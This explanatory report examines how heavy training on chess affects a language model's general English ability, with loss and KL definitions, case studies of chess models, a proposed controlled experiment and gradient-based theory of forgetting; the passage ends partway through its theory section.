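# How over-trained narrow models lose general language ability, and what this implies for transfer in specialised AI systems

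## Background: how a language model becomes a specialist

A language model is a computer program that predicts text. Most well-known ones can handle many kinds of text, including letters, recipes, computer code and written records of chess games. Developers also build specialist models, trained mainly for one domain, and this training can make them worse at others. An informal report describes an extreme case in which a language model trained very heavily on chess rejects text that is not chess, while other language models still handle that text. The report doesn't name any of the models or give measurements. It also doesn't describe how the developers made the chess model or what the rejecting consisted of, and the explanation depends heavily on both.

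### Tokens, prediction and loss

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The chess line "1. e4 e5 2. Nf3 Nc6" records four moves: a white pawn goes to the square e4, a black pawn to e5, a white knight to f3 and a black knight to c6. The model receives this line as a sequence of tokens, just as it does the English sentence "The dog slept by the fire." A common word like "dog" is usually one token, while "Nf3" may be two or three. Because game records are plain text, Feng, Luo and colleagues could train a model on them in the same way as on prose (*ChessGPT*, 2023).

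*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a model that assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary as the possible next one, given the tokens so far. After "The dog slept by the", a good model of English gives "fire" and "door" a reasonable probability and "Nf3" almost none. After "1. e4 e5 2.", a model trained on many chess games favours "Nf3". To generate text, the program picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the end and repeats. The probabilities sum to one whatever the input, so a bare language model cannot reject text and will produce some continuation of any input its vocabulary covers.

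The loss is the average penalty for these predictions. For a text of T tokens it is

L = −(1/T) Σ log p(actual token | tokens before it).

With natural logarithms, a probability of 0.5 for the actual token gives a loss of 0.69, a probability of 0.01 gives 4.6, and a probability of 0.0001 gives 9.2. Training calculates which direction to change each of the model's weights (the adjustable numbers inside it) to lower the total loss, then moves every weight a small step in its direction. The total includes only tokens in the training text, so if that text is all chess, the quality of the model's English does not affect the loss.

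### Pretraining, fine-tuning and their variants

Pretraining is the first and broadest round of training, on large amounts of text from the web, books and reference works. Jurafsky and Martin give the example of Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion weights and was trained on more than 15 trillion tokens. Collections of this size also contain some chess. Feng and colleagues, for example, built part of their dataset by extracting chess-related text from general web collections and Wikipedia. Pretraining data therefore usually includes both running examples in some form.

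Fine-tuning continues training on a smaller and usually narrower dataset. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the developer supplies the outputs, for instance the answer "Nc6" to the prompt "1. e4 e5 2. Nf3", and the model learns to reproduce them under the same kind of loss as in pretraining. When the developer trains the model on raw text from the new domain, as though it came at the end of the pretraining data, Jurafsky and Martin also call this continued pretraining.

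In reinforcement learning (RL), the model generates the outputs it is trained on. For example, it proposes a reply to "1. e4 e5 2. Nf3", and a scoring program returns a reward, perhaps 1 if a strong chess engine approves the move and 0 otherwise. The update then makes well-rewarded outputs more likely. In *Lecture 10* of a course on training after pretraining, Lambert distinguishes the methods by the source of their samples, which is a fixed dataset for SFT and the current model for RL.

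To say how much any of this has changed a model, researchers often use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For distributions P and Q over the same outcomes,

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log [P(x) / Q(x)].

Suppose that after "The dog slept by the" a pretrained model puts 0.99 of its probability on English words and 0.01 on chess moves, and that after chess training the split is even. Counting only these two groups, the divergence is about 0.64 with the pretrained model as P and about 1.61 with the roles swapped. The divergence also depends on the prompt, and after "1. e4 e5 2." the same two models might barely differ. It is impossible to sum over every possible passage of text, so people sample text from one model, score it under both and average the difference in log-probability, as Lambert shows. Many RL set-ups subtract a multiple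 of the divergence from the reward to keep the model near its starting point, although Lambert lists several 2026 recipes that have dropped this penalty.

LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is one of several methods that train only a small set of added weights. A 4,096-by-4,096 weight matrix holds about 16.8 million numbers. LoRA freezes that matrix and adds the product of two thin matrices to it, for example 4,096 by 8 and 8 by 4,096, so that training adjusts only 65,536 numbers. The developer can remove this product and recover the original model exactly. While the product is in place, however, it can change the output on English as well as on chess, so the model can still lose an ability even though its original weights are frozen.

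Replay means mixing some of the earlier, broader data into the narrow training, say one page of English for every nine pages of games. Sentences like "The dog slept by the fire" then still count toward the loss, so an update that damages the model's English increases the loss. Lambert describes a similar method in RL. When OpenAI trained InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model, it added next-token training on pretraining text to repair drops on public language benchmarks.

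### Two routes to a chess model

A developer can train a chess model from scratch, starting with random weights and using game records as the only text. Such a model never learned English, so its failure on "The dog slept by the fire" is a lack of training rather than forgetting. KinGPT, the 25-million-parameter model in *Generalization or Memorization?* (2026), has no ability outside chess puzzles. The developer also chooses the model's vocabulary. If it contains only the characters in game records, it may lack some letters of the alphabet, and the software then fails on an English sentence before the model computes anything.

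The other way is to fine-tune a general model on chess. Feng and colleagues made ChessGPT by taking RedPajama-3B-base, an open general-purpose model with 3 billion weights, and training it further on games, chess books, blogs and forum posts. The base model could already use English, so a decline in its English would be forgetting in the proper sense, where new training makes a model worse at something it could do before. Much of the new data was ordinary prose, which probably makes ChessGPT a milder case than a model fine-tuned on bare moves. *UniMaia* (2026) offers weak evidence for this, as a version of ChessGPT specialised further in predicting moves did worse as the language component of an instruction-following chess system.

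The informal report does not say whether its chess model started from random weights, and comparing that model with "other models" cannot make up for this. If the chess model did start from random weights, the others may handle English simply because they were trained on some. A more informative comparison would test one model on the same English text before and after chess training.

In this report, an over-trained model is one that has kept training on narrow data well past the point where its performance on that data stops improving much. A developer can find that point by leaving some games out of training and watching the model's loss on them, which falls steeply and then flattens. Over-training differs from overfitting, where the loss on the left-out games starts to rise because the model has memorised its training examples. A model that always trains on new games could be over-trained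 without overfitting.

Some researchers also use "overtraining" to mean extended pretraining, which is broad pretraining on far more text than usual for the model's size. Hoffmann and colleagues found in 2022 that, for a fixed computing budget, the number of weights and the number of training tokens should grow about equally, each roughly with the square root of the budget. But Jurafsky and Martin explain that developers often prefer a smaller model trained for longer on more data, because a large model takes more computation every time someone uses it. Llama 3.1 405B was trained on about 37 tokens per weight; a model with 8 billion weights trained on the same text would get nearly 1,900. Even then, the text stays broad and English remains part of the loss to the end, so a finding about one kind of "overtrained" model can't be applied to the other without further argument.

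### What "rejects" can mean

On the mildest reading, the model gives non-chess text a very low probability. To measure this, a researcher feeds in English passages, records the probability of each actual token and averages the losses, which are the negative natural logarithms of those probabilities. Researchers often report the result as perplexity, which is *e* raised to the average loss. An average loss of 4.6 corresponds to a perplexity of about 100, as if the model were choosing among 100 equally likely tokens at each step. Jurafsky and Martin warn that perplexity is very sensitive to how a model splits text into tokens. It is therefore a poor way to compare a chess model that splits English into letters with a general model that uses whole words, though dividing the total log-probability by the number of characters helps. Comparing one model before and after fine-tuning avoids the problem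 if the developer keeps the same vocabulary.

A language model can answer a question at length even when it assigns very low probability to text about the subject. Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford trained a 13-billion-parameter model called talkie only on text from before 1931. According to The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks*, they then measured how improbable nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events were to the model. Improbability rose sharply for events after 1930. Yet when asked about the world of 2026, the model gave a long answer that included steamships and railways.

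"Rejects" might instead mean that the model responds to English with chess moves. For example, a user types "The dog slept by the" and the model continues with "Nf3 Nc6". Perplexity on English can miss this, because a model could predict an English passage passably to its last word and then switch to moves. The natural way to measure it is to collect a few hundred English prompts, sample several continuations of each, and calculate the share that a chess notation parser accepts. Adding up the probabilities of all chess moves directly after each prompt is also useful, because it can detect a drift towards chess before any moves appear in the samples.

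A model can also decline a request, with a reply such as "I can only discuss chess". That reply is a grammatical English sentence, and if the model declines only off-topic requests, it must also have processed each request well enough to tell it from chess. This is evidence that the model retains a fair amount of English, unless it gives one memorised sentence after every input. Refusals often result from deliberate training. Jurafsky and Martin illustrate preference training, in which a model learns to favour one of two replies, with a question about how to embezzle money and a refusal as the better reply. A developer can also produce refusals without changing the weights, by placing an instruction before the user's text.

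Measuring this kind of rejection means counting refusals over a range of ordinary requests, with human raters or a classifier, and repeating the test without the developer's instruction. The software around the model is also worth checking, because a game program that accepts only legal moves will reject every English sentence, whatever the model inside it could have done.

### Forgetting, suppression and erasure

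The term "catastrophic forgetting" goes back to work on much smaller networks. In 1989 McCloskey and Cohen trained a network on the 17 sums that add one to a single-digit number until it had learned them thoroughly, and then trained it on the 17 sums that add two. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) reports that accuracy on the old sums fell from 100% to 20% within one to five rounds of training on the new ones, to 1% five rounds later, and to zero by 15 rounds. Psychologists already knew that new learning interferes with old learning in people, but more gradually. McCloskey and Cohen called the network's abrupt loss "catastrophic interference", though "catastrophic forgetting" became the more common name. Their work and a paper by Ratcliff brought the problem to wide attention. The suspected cause was that a network stores everything it has learned in a single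 set of weights, which is also what allows it to generalise.

A network that scores zero on the old sums may still retain something of them. Hetherington and Seidenberg therefore measured "savings", the time a network needs to relearn the original material. French reports that networks that seemed to have forgotten everything could often relearn it very quickly, although later work found that this is not true of all catastrophic forgetting.

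Researchers now make the same distinction by looking inside the model. An ability is suppressed if the model stops showing it but keeps the internal features that support it, and erased if those features are lost. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) measure suppression and erasure separately in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*. They pretrained small models on an artificial grammar, then fine-tuned them on text that left out some of its rules, with no replay. To measure suppression, they counted how often a model's own output still used the omitted rules. To measure erasure, they replaced a rule in the input that fine-tuning had kept with an equivalent omitted rule, and checked whether the model's internal activity stayed the same. The two measures fell at very different speeds.

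Researchers can look for suppression without examining a model's internals. One way is to change the prompt. *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Models via Implicit Inference* describes recovering some lost abilities by translating the request into another language. Another way is the savings test, which measures how quickly a model relearns a lost ability. Suppose a chess model answers every prompt with moves. If it recovers its English after training on a few hundred sentences, while a network with random weights needs far more text to reach the same level, then much of what supports English was probably still in place.

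## Case reports: what chess-trained models do with text that is not chess

The report of a chess model that rejects ordinary text is still an anecdote, and no first-hand account of it appears to be public. No published study seems to have tested this directly by training one language model on more and more chess and checking how it handles other text along the way. But several chess models have public documentation, ranging from one that was never trained on English sentences to one that still writes fluent English after chess training that updated all of its weights. Their developers tested them almost entirely on chess, so the evidence mostly concerns English about chess.

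### Models trained only on game records

The simplest case is *chessLLM*, a hobbyist's model with 94.4 million weights. Its developer trained it from random weights on games from the chess site Lichess. Its 40-entry vocabulary covers only the characters used in move notation. The only letters among them are the lower-case a to h and x, and the capitals K, Q, R, B, N and O. Ten of the twenty letters in "The dog slept by the fire" therefore have no entry. If the software drops these letters instead of stopping with an error, the model receives "he dg e b he fe". Either way, the model would be unable to handle English, and the amount of chess training would have nothing to do with it.

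The same developer used the same architecture and training code to train a second model, miniLLM, on ordinary text, so the network's design does not explain why chessLLM cannot use English.

chessLLM also fails on some chess text. Chess programs often describe a position with a FEN string, a short line of characters that lists the pieces row by row. The developer warns that these strings are meaningless to the model, which needs the moves of the game so far. Even in its own notation it copes badly with unfamiliar games. When it played itself, 99.22% of its moves were legal, but it forfeited 24 of 60 games against the chess engine Stockfish by making an illegal move. The developer's explanation is that Stockfish quickly steers the game away from the kinds of position in the training data.

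### General models fine-tuned on chess

Unlike chessLLM, a general model already has English ability that it could lose. ChessGPT is the best-documented case of such a model trained on chess. Feng and colleagues trained it on 17.5 million Lichess games, 3 million games between chess engines and 3.2 million puzzles. They also included about 8,000 chess books, 73,200 blog articles, 140,000 forum posts and another 245,000 games with written comments between the moves. The training loss therefore included English throughout, although nearly all of that English was about chess.

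Feng and colleagues put a series of chess questions to RedPajama-3B-base and to ChessGPT-Base, the same model after chess training. The two performed about equally well. Each sometimes gave a factual answer, and neither could write coherent commentary on a move. This counts against a dramatic loss of English, but the test is weak because the original model was not good at answering questions, and an informal reading of sample answers would probably miss a moderate decline.

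The team also fine-tuned ChessGPT-Base on conversations about chess and general conversations from four public datasets to make a chat version, ChessGPT-Chat. The chat version gave more factual answers but was somewhat worse at keeping track of a game. Given a long artificial game and the starting square of the next move, it named a legal destination 85.1% of the time, compared with 92.8% for ChessGPT-Base. Feng and colleagues suggest a possible trade-off between language ability and tracking the game. If they are right, language training can weaken a model's chess, which is the reverse of the reported observation.

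C1-4B had far less ordinary prose in its training data, yet it still writes well. In *Grounded Chess Reasoning in Language Models via Master Distillation*, Tang, Wen and colleagues (2026) started from Qwen3-4B-Instruct, an open general model that already followed instructions. They first fine-tuned it on about 40,000 puzzles with written solutions. They produced the solutions by giving a larger language model Stockfish's best line and telling it to reason as though it did not know the answer. Each solution was 4 to 10 sentences long and put chess notation into words, for example by adding "queen takes h7 with check" after "Qxh7+". Tang and colleagues updated all the weights instead of using LoRA because they thought the model had to acquire new knowledge rather than adapt what it had.

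They then used RL on about 40,000 other puzzles, with a reward of 1 when the final move matched Stockfish's and 0 otherwise. The recipe they followed drops the KL penalty, but they retained it to keep the solutions short. However, RL started from the chess-fine-tuned model, so the penalty probably did little to hold C1-4B near the original Qwen model. Accuracy rose from almost zero to 48.1% on 900 test puzzles.

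In *Language Models That Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026) later asked GPT-5.6-Sol, a strong OpenAI model, to grade explanations from several systems. C1-4B scored 4.94 out of 5 for fluency, close to the 4.99 that GPT-5.6-Sol gave its own explanations. So a developer can change every weight in a general model solely for chess and still get a model that writes good English about chess. The result is weak evidence for anything broader, because the training text was itself English. Tang and colleagues also used performance on held-out puzzles to decide when to stop each stage, so C1-4B is not over-trained in the sense used here.

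ChessLLM, a general model fine-tuned on bare moves, is a closer match to the anecdote. It is not the hobbyist's model, whose name differs only in capitalisation. According to *Generalization or Memorization?*, Zhang and colleagues made ChessLLM in 2025 by training OpenLLaMA-3B, another open general model, on a large set of positions paired with Stockfish's best moves. It produced legal moves 99.11% of the time. But Zhang and colleagues have not released the model, the dataset or the training code, so outsiders cannot test how the training affected its English.

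*Learning the Latent Rules of a Game from Data* (2024) comes closer to varying the amount of training. Pretrained models with 28 million and 125 million weights were fine-tuned on 1,000 to 1,000,000 chess examples, with different numbers of passes over the data. More examples led to fewer invented moves and better solutions. These results measure chess ability, but a study with the same design could also have recorded the loss on English at every step with very little extra compute.

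### A language model joined to a chess network

Queen, the system that Bhaskar and colleagues built, gets much of its chess knowledge from a separate network. That network comes from the Leela Chess Zero project, has 240 million weights, and plays at a nearly superhuman level but produces no language. The team connected it to SmolLM3-3B, a general language model, by inserting 16 new blocks with about 470 million weights in total. Each block lets the language model draw on the chess network's internal activity, and a gate multiplies the block's contribution by tanh(α). Because α starts at zero, the blocks add nothing at first and the language model behaves exactly as before.

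In the first phase of training, the system answered questions about positions, such as which pieces stand on a given file or which moves give check. Bhaskar and colleagues froze both original networks and trained only the new blocks and 76 new tokens, one for each square and each type of piece. They added these tokens partly because words like "bishop" and "knight" have meanings outside chess. They also mixed in some questions from earlier stages to prevent forgetting, but these were chess questions and could not have protected general English. At the end of the phase, a developer could still remove the added parts and recover SmolLM3 unchanged.

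That is no longer true of the finished system. The next stage used 8,402 chess explanations written by GPT-5.6-Sol. Its published settings include a learning rate, which sets the size of each update, for the language model. This rate was a tenth of the one for the new blocks. Seven more rounds followed, each with between 150,000 and 285,000 explanations. In these rounds, the language model's learning rate was ten times higher than in the earlier stage, and Queen's estimated rating rose from 1782 to 2697, close to that of a typical grandmaster.

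All of this makes Queen a good candidate for a loss of general ability, but Bhaskar and colleagues evaluated it only on chess, measuring its playing strength, the soundness of the lines it predicted and the quality of its explanations. Its fluency score was 4.45, the lowest of the five systems they compared. That could reflect some damage to its English. It could also reflect the grading instructions, which counted whether an explanation justified its moves, or the last seven rounds of training, which used text that another model had merged from several explanations. Without a score for SmolLM3 before the chess training, it is impossible to separate these causes.

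### ChessGPT-play: further training on bare moves

An experiment in an appendix to *UniMaia* is the closest published parallel to the reported observation. The UniMaia system plays chess according to written instructions, such as a request for a certain opening or level of play. A frozen chess network proposes the moves. A language model processes the instruction, and additional layers use its internal activity to adjust the chess network's choices. The language model is called a text encoder because the system uses only this activity, not the words the model would predict.

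The standard text encoder is ChessGPT-Base with a LoRA adapter. For the experiment, Siu and Istead, who built UniMaia, first trained ChessGPT-Base further on Lichess games from 2013 and called the result ChessGPT-play. Each training example consisted of a prompt, an end-of-text marker and a game record, and the model learned to predict the moves. The appendix does not state whether this step changed all the weights or only a small added set.

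The training loss levelled off within about 50 steps, but the entropy of the model's predictions continued to fall. Entropy measures how spread out a probability distribution is:

H = −Σ p(x) log p(x).

If a model gives four moves equal probability, the entropy is 1.39. If it gives one of them a probability of 0.97 and each of the others 0.01, the entropy is 0.17. Entropy depends only on the model's own probabilities, whereas the loss also depends on which move the player made, so entropy can fall while the loss stays flat. Suppose that in one position players choose move A 70% of the time and move B 30% of the time. A model that gives A a probability of 0.60 and B 0.40 has an average loss of 0.63 and an entropy of 0.67. One that gives A 0.79 and B 0.21 has the same average loss, to two decimal places, but an entropy of only 0.51. On average, the second model's lower loss when players choose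 A roughly offsets its higher loss when they choose B.

So ChessGPT-play was becoming more confident without becoming more accurate. The falling entropy also shows that its predictions kept changing after its chess had stopped visibly improving, which fits the definition of over-training.

Siu and Istead then used ChessGPT-play as the text encoder and trained the rest of the system as usual. They also trained a version with the end-of-text marker in UniMaia's training examples, to match the format of ChessGPT-play's training data. Each score is the share of positions in which the system's first choice matched the human player's move. The last row gives the gap between the best and worst of four repeat runs of a similar system.

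| Text encoder | Following a described opening | Following other instructions | Predicting human moves | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChessGPT-Base | 0.6625 | 0.4448 | 0.5297 | 0.5457 |
| ChessGPT-play | 0.6355 | 0.4445 | 0.5314 | 0.5371 |
| ChessGPT-play, matching format | 0.6494 | 0.4453 | 0.5281 | 0.5409 |
| Gap between repeat runs | 0.0151 | 0.0044 | 0.0066 | 0.0065 |

*UniMaia* suggests that the mean score is lower because specialisation harms general instruction-following. The separate scores only partly support this. Performance on the broader instructions barely changed, and the prediction of human moves improved slightly. Nearly all of the decline was in following openings, where the score dropped by 0.027, more than the gap between repeat runs. Matching the format recovered about half of that drop, and the rest could be chance.

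ChessGPT-play did not clearly get worse when used on its own, either. It predicted human moves with 0.4343 accuracy, compared with 0.4375 for ChessGPT-Base, and was slightly better at openings. The appendix calls its results on human moves poor, but the comparison there is with complete UniMaia systems, which include a strong chess network.

Another comparison in the same appendix shows that chess training can also improve a text encoder. In an earlier version of the system, RedPajama-3B-base had a mean score of 0.4850, and ChessGPT-Base, which was trained on games mixed with prose, scored about 0.036 higher, at 0.5206. In the later experiment, extra training on moves lowered the score by about 0.009. These results fit the idea that the mix of data mattered more than its subject, but two comparisons from different versions of a system are weak evidence.

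The experiment's design resembles the anecdote. The researchers gave one model extra training on moves, continued after the loss had stopped improving, and then tested the model in a role that depends on reading English. The outcome was much milder than rejection. But every prompt was about chess, so the experiment could not have detected a loss of ability to handle recipes or letters.

### Why these models are hard to compare

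When two chess models respond differently to the same English sentence, it is hard to tell why, because any two of these models differ in several ways, including their starting weights. chessLLM started from random weights, ChessGPT from a model that continues text, and C1-4B from a model that follows instructions. Given "The dog slept by the", a model that follows instructions might ask what the user wants, which an observer could mistake for a failure.

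The amount of prose in the training data ranges from none for chessLLM to thousands of books for ChessGPT. The number of passes over the data varies even more. Tang and colleagues stopped training early, while one version of KinGPT, the small puzzle model, was trained on 25 billion characters drawn from only 54,681 positions, which implies thousands of passes. A model that has seen the same positions thousands of times may have narrowed because it memorised them, and equally long training on new games might have a different effect.

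Even when a model can encode English, its vocabulary could change how much chess training interferes with its English. Queen has its own tokens for pieces and squares, so its chess training may have had little effect on the ordinary word "bishop". ChessGPT, however, learned about chess bishops through the same word that a news article about the church would use.

Prompt format can have large effects on performance. *fine tuning is not sufficient for capability elicitation*, a post from a 2023–24 research training programme, describes fine-tuning GPT-3.5 to play chess in two formats. The model did much better when the game so far appeared as one block of notation than when each move was a separate chat message. Feng and colleagues found that adding a single character, an opening curly bracket, to the prompt raised ChessGPT-Base's accuracy at judging which side was ahead from 43.1% to 53.7%.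 The bracket helped because it introduces written comments in game records.

The effect can also go in opposite directions for similar models. In *Generalization or Memorization?*, adding a sentence stating how many moves were needed to force checkmate raised OpenLLaMA's share of legal moves from 5.5% to 20.0% but cut RedPajama's from 19.3% to 3.1%. Both models have about 3 billion weights and were trained on the same collection of text. Since a true and relevant sentence can change a model's chess performance this much, one unsuccessful English prompt is poor evidence that a model has lost its ability to use English.

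### A test that would isolate the amount of chess training

A clean test would start with two copies of one open pretrained model and keep the tokenizer fixed. One copy would train only on chess games. The other would train for the same number of steps on ordinary text similar to the pretraining data, because further training on any subject can change a model's English. Both would use the same batch size and the same constant learning rate after a short warm-up. The more common method lowers the learning rate towards the end, so a model saved halfway through a long run is not equivalent to one that finished a short run.

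Siu and Istead collected about 5.2 billion games from Lichess, so the chess copy could train for a very long time without seeing the same game twice. The researcher would save both copies after 50 steps, then after 100, 200, and so on, doubling up to 51,200. It makes sense to start this early because ChessGPT-play's loss levelled off after about 50 steps.

At each point, the researcher measures the loss on games left out of training. The same passages of fiction, news and computer code then go to both copies. The cost of chess training after n steps is

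F(n) = L_chess(n) − L_control(n),

where each L is a copy's average loss on the non-chess passages. The important comparison is between F at the point where chess performance levels off and F at the end. If F rises quickly and then stays flat, the switch to chess did the damage and over-training added little. If F continues to grow long after chess performance has levelled off, the amount of training matters in its own right, as the anecdote suggests.

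The researcher should also count how often the model continues ordinary prompts with chess moves, because the loss may not show this. They should test each prompt in several formats, including plain text, a question with space for an answer, and text after an end-of-text marker. If the model fails in only one format, that format is a more likely cause than a general loss of English.

Training two more copies would separate the main alternative explanations. One would train on a small set of games many times, for the same number of steps, to measure the effect of repetition. The other would train on a mix of nine-tenths games and one-tenth ordinary text, to measure the effect of the data mix. The experiment needs several repeats with different random orderings of the data, because in UniMaia the gap between repeat runs was almost as large as the drop in the mean score.

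A small version of this experiment would need little hardware. chessLLM's developer trained it on a single laptop graphics card with 8 gigabytes of memory, and the code already works for both chess and ordinary text. The researcher would have to give the model a vocabulary that covers both from the start, train it on ordinary text first, and then switch to games. A model of that size has limited English to lose, so a result from a model with at least 3 billion weights would be more convincing.

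## Theory: why training on one kind of text lowers the probability of the rest

The experiment just described would measure how a model's loss on English changes as chess training goes on. We can make a first guess at the result with a short calculation, starting from how a language model turns scores into probabilities.

### The push on absent tokens

At each position in a text, the model computes a score z for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function converts the scores into probabilities:

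p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j).

If token a comes next, the loss at that position is

L = −log p_a = log Σ_j exp(z_j) − z_a.

The derivative of the first term with respect to z_i is p_i. The derivative of −z_a is −1 for the actual token and 0 for every other token. Together they give

∂L/∂z_i = p_i − q_i,

where the target q_i is 1 for the actual token and 0 for the rest.

Plain gradient descent changes each score by −η(p_i − q_i), where η is the learning rate. Suppose the next move in a game is "Nf3", counted here as one token, and the model gives "Nf3" a probability of 0.6 and "fire" a probability of 0.001. The score of "Nf3" rises by 0.4η and the score of "fire" falls by 0.001η. Softmax never gives a token a probability of exactly zero, so training lowers the score of "fire" at every position in every game. This happens because the probabilities must sum to one, so any probability on "fire"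 reduces what is left for the move the player made, even though the games contain no evidence against "fire" as an English word.

An English word's probability can rise briefly even as training lowers its score. Suppose two moves appear equally often in the data, but the model gives one a probability of 0.90, the other 0.05, and an English word the remaining 0.05. On average, a training step then lowers the score of the overrated move by 0.40η and that of the English word by only 0.05η, so the English word gains probability. Once the model gives the two moves roughly equal probabilities, the English word loses probability again.

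### A four-token example

Take a vocabulary of two chess tokens and two English tokens, each with a starting probability of 0.25. The scores ignore context, and the training data contain only the chess tokens, equally often. By symmetry, the chess tokens always have one score and the English tokens another. If d is the gap between the two scores, each English token has probability

p_E = 1 / (2(1 + e^d)),

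and each chess token has 1/2 − p_E. The average target for a chess token is 1/2, so its score rises at the rate p_E, while an English token's score falls at the same rate. The gap therefore grows at the rate

d′(t) = 2p_E = 1 / (1 + e^d),

where t is the training time, meaning the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. Multiplying both sides by 1 + e^d and integrating from d = 0 at t = 0 gives

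d + e^d = t + 1.

| Training time t | Score gap d | Probability of each English token | Loss on a chess token | Loss on an English token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 1.386 | 1.39 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 0.051 | 0.801 | 2.98 |
| 100 | 4.57 | 0.0051 | 0.703 | 5.27 |
| 1,000 | 6.90 | 0.00050 | 0.694 | 7.60 |
| 10,000 | 9.21 | 0.00005 | 0.693 | 9.90 |

Between t = 100 and t = 10,000, the chess loss falls by about 0.01, which a developer could easily miss in the noise of a training curve. Over the same period, the loss on an English token rises by about 4.6. At a gap of d, the English loss rises e^d times as fast as the chess loss falls. This ratio grows from about 96 at t = 100 to about 10,000 at t = 10,000.

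Even so, each further step does less harm than the one before. For large t, the English loss is close to log(2t), so it rises by about 0.69 whenever the training time doubles. If real models behaved like this, F(n) in the proposed experiment would grow by a steady amount from each saved copy to the next and never level off. With a little replay, it would level off. If each English token made up 5% of the data, for example, its probability would settle at 0.05.

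Most developers use Adam or a similar optimiser rather than plain gradient descent. These optimisers keep running averages of each weight's gradient and of the gradient's square, and divide the first by the square root of the second. A gradient that always has the same sign therefore produces a step of nearly full size, however small the gradient is. Kar (2026), in *Why Adaptive Optimizers Underestimate Rare Tokens*, studied the consequences in a model much like the four-token example. Under plain gradient descent, the push on an absent token weakens in proportion to its probability, whereas under sign descent, a simplified optimiser that uses only the sign of each gradient, the token's score falls by the same amount at every step. In the four-token example, with equal numbers of the two chess tokens in every batch, sign descent would make the gap 2t, and the English loss at t = 10 would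 be about 20.7 instead of 2.98.

Adam also makes models assign too little probability to tokens that are rare but not absent. The size of the bias depends on how the gaps between a token's appearances compare with the optimiser's memory, which is roughly the number of steps over which it averages squared gradients. Kar's formula for RMSProp, a close relative of Adam, shows that if a token appears at regular intervals five times as long as the memory, its probability settles at 22% of its true frequency. With random intervals, the typical figure in Kar's simulation was about 3%. Occasional appearances of an English word in a chess dataset may therefore do less to maintain its probability than their frequency suggests.

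### How context can protect English

The four-token example exaggerates the damage because its scores ignore context. A real model computes a list of features h from the text so far. It then scores each token i with the dot product w_i · h, where w_i is the token's output embedding, a list of weights. The features after "1. e4 e5 2." can differ greatly from those after "The dog slept by the".

Suppose the example has one chess context and one English context, each with a fixed feature list of Euclidean length 1, and let s be the dot product of the two lists. All scores start at zero. Training on the chess context moves each output embedding only along the chess features, so a score gap of d after chess text becomes a gap of s × d after English text. If s is 1, the two contexts are identical to the model and the table above applies. If s is 0.1, each English token still has a probability of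 0.19 in the English context at t = 100, and 0.14 at t = 10,000. If s is 0, training does not change the probabilities in the English context, even though the model almost never produces an English word after chess text.

At the start of a document, nothing distinguishes English from chess, so s is 1 and chess training has its full effect on the prediction of the first token. A chess-trained model could therefore begin almost every text with a chess move but still continue an English paragraph normally. This is another reason to test each prompt in several formats.

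Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, derive the general rule for a single step. To a first approximation, the change in log-probabilities in another context is

−η × A × K × G.

G is the predicted probabilities minus the target in the training context. K measures how similarly the scores in the two contexts depend on the model's weights. A converts changes in scores into changes in log-probabilities. In a small network for recognising handwritten digits, training on an image of a 4 raised the probability of "4" for similar-looking 9s and had little effect on images that looked different. The rule is a useful guide to a long training run only if the relative similarities stay fairly stable. A model's internal features drift during fine-tuning, though Luo and colleagues report that the drift is slow.

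Preference training can also lower the probability of English by penalising other outputs. Suppose the model gives one good move a probability of 0.70, another good move 0.20, "fire" 0.09 and a bad move 0.01. Penalising the bad move reverses the gradient, so the other three scores rise in proportion to their probabilities. After one step with η = 1, the probabilities are about 0.80, 0.14, 0.06 and 0.002. "Fire" has lost more than a third of its probability, although the penalty was on a different token. Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect. It is strongest when the penalised output was already unlikely.

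### Shared weights

Chess and English also share the weights that compute the features. Write θ for all the model's weights, and g_C and g_E for the gradients of its chess loss and its English loss. One step of chess training changes the weights by −ηg_C. A Taylor expansion gives the new English loss:

L_E(θ − ηg_C) ≈ L_E(θ) − η g_E · g_C + ½η² g_Cᵀ H_E g_C.

Here H_E is the matrix of second derivatives of the English loss, which describes how sharply that loss curves.

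The term −η g_E · g_C depends on the overlap between the two gradients. If they point in similar directions, the chess step also lowers the English loss, which is positive transfer. If they point in opposite directions, English gets worse. For a well-trained general model there is some reason to expect opposition. Suppose a fraction α of the pretraining text was chess and the rest English, and pretraining reached a minimum of the combined loss. At a minimum the combined gradient is zero, so

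α g_C + (1 − α) g_E = 0, and therefore g_E = −[α / (1 − α)] g_C.

The two gradients then point in exactly opposite directions, so any small step that improves chess makes English worse. But if only one token in a thousand was chess, the English gradient is about a thousandth as long as the chess gradient, so each step has only a small effect on English. Real pretraining also stops short of an exact minimum, so chess training could still improve English.

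The curvature term matters even when the overlap is zero. Suppose the English loss is at a minimum and chess training moves the weights a distance of 0.1. If the curvature in that direction is 4, the English loss rises by ½ × 4 × 0.1² = 0.02. If the curvature is 100, the loss rises by 0.5. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (Watts, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that this term dominates after long pretraining because the gradient of the old loss is small by that point. Forgetting from fine-tuning is then about half the squared distance the weights moved, multiplied by the curvature in that direction.

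They checked this estimate on models with 60 million weights, fine-tuned on computer code. It was accurate at low fine-tuning learning rates but usually too high, and it became less accurate at higher rates and after longer pretraining, so it works better as a rough upper limit than as a forecast. Experiments also support the role of curvature. When Watts and colleagues pretrained a model with an optimiser that favours flat regions of the loss, fine-tuning raised its pretraining loss by 0.1 instead of 0.5, at the same loss on the new data. Some learning-rate schedules have a similar effect.

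For a simpler kind of model it is possible to add up all the steps exactly. Hidekel and Raviv (2026), in *Catastrophic Forgetting is Low-Rank*, consider a network with frozen features in which training changes only a final linear layer. The change in its outputs on the old task is

Δf_old = −K_ON K_NN⁻¹ r_N.

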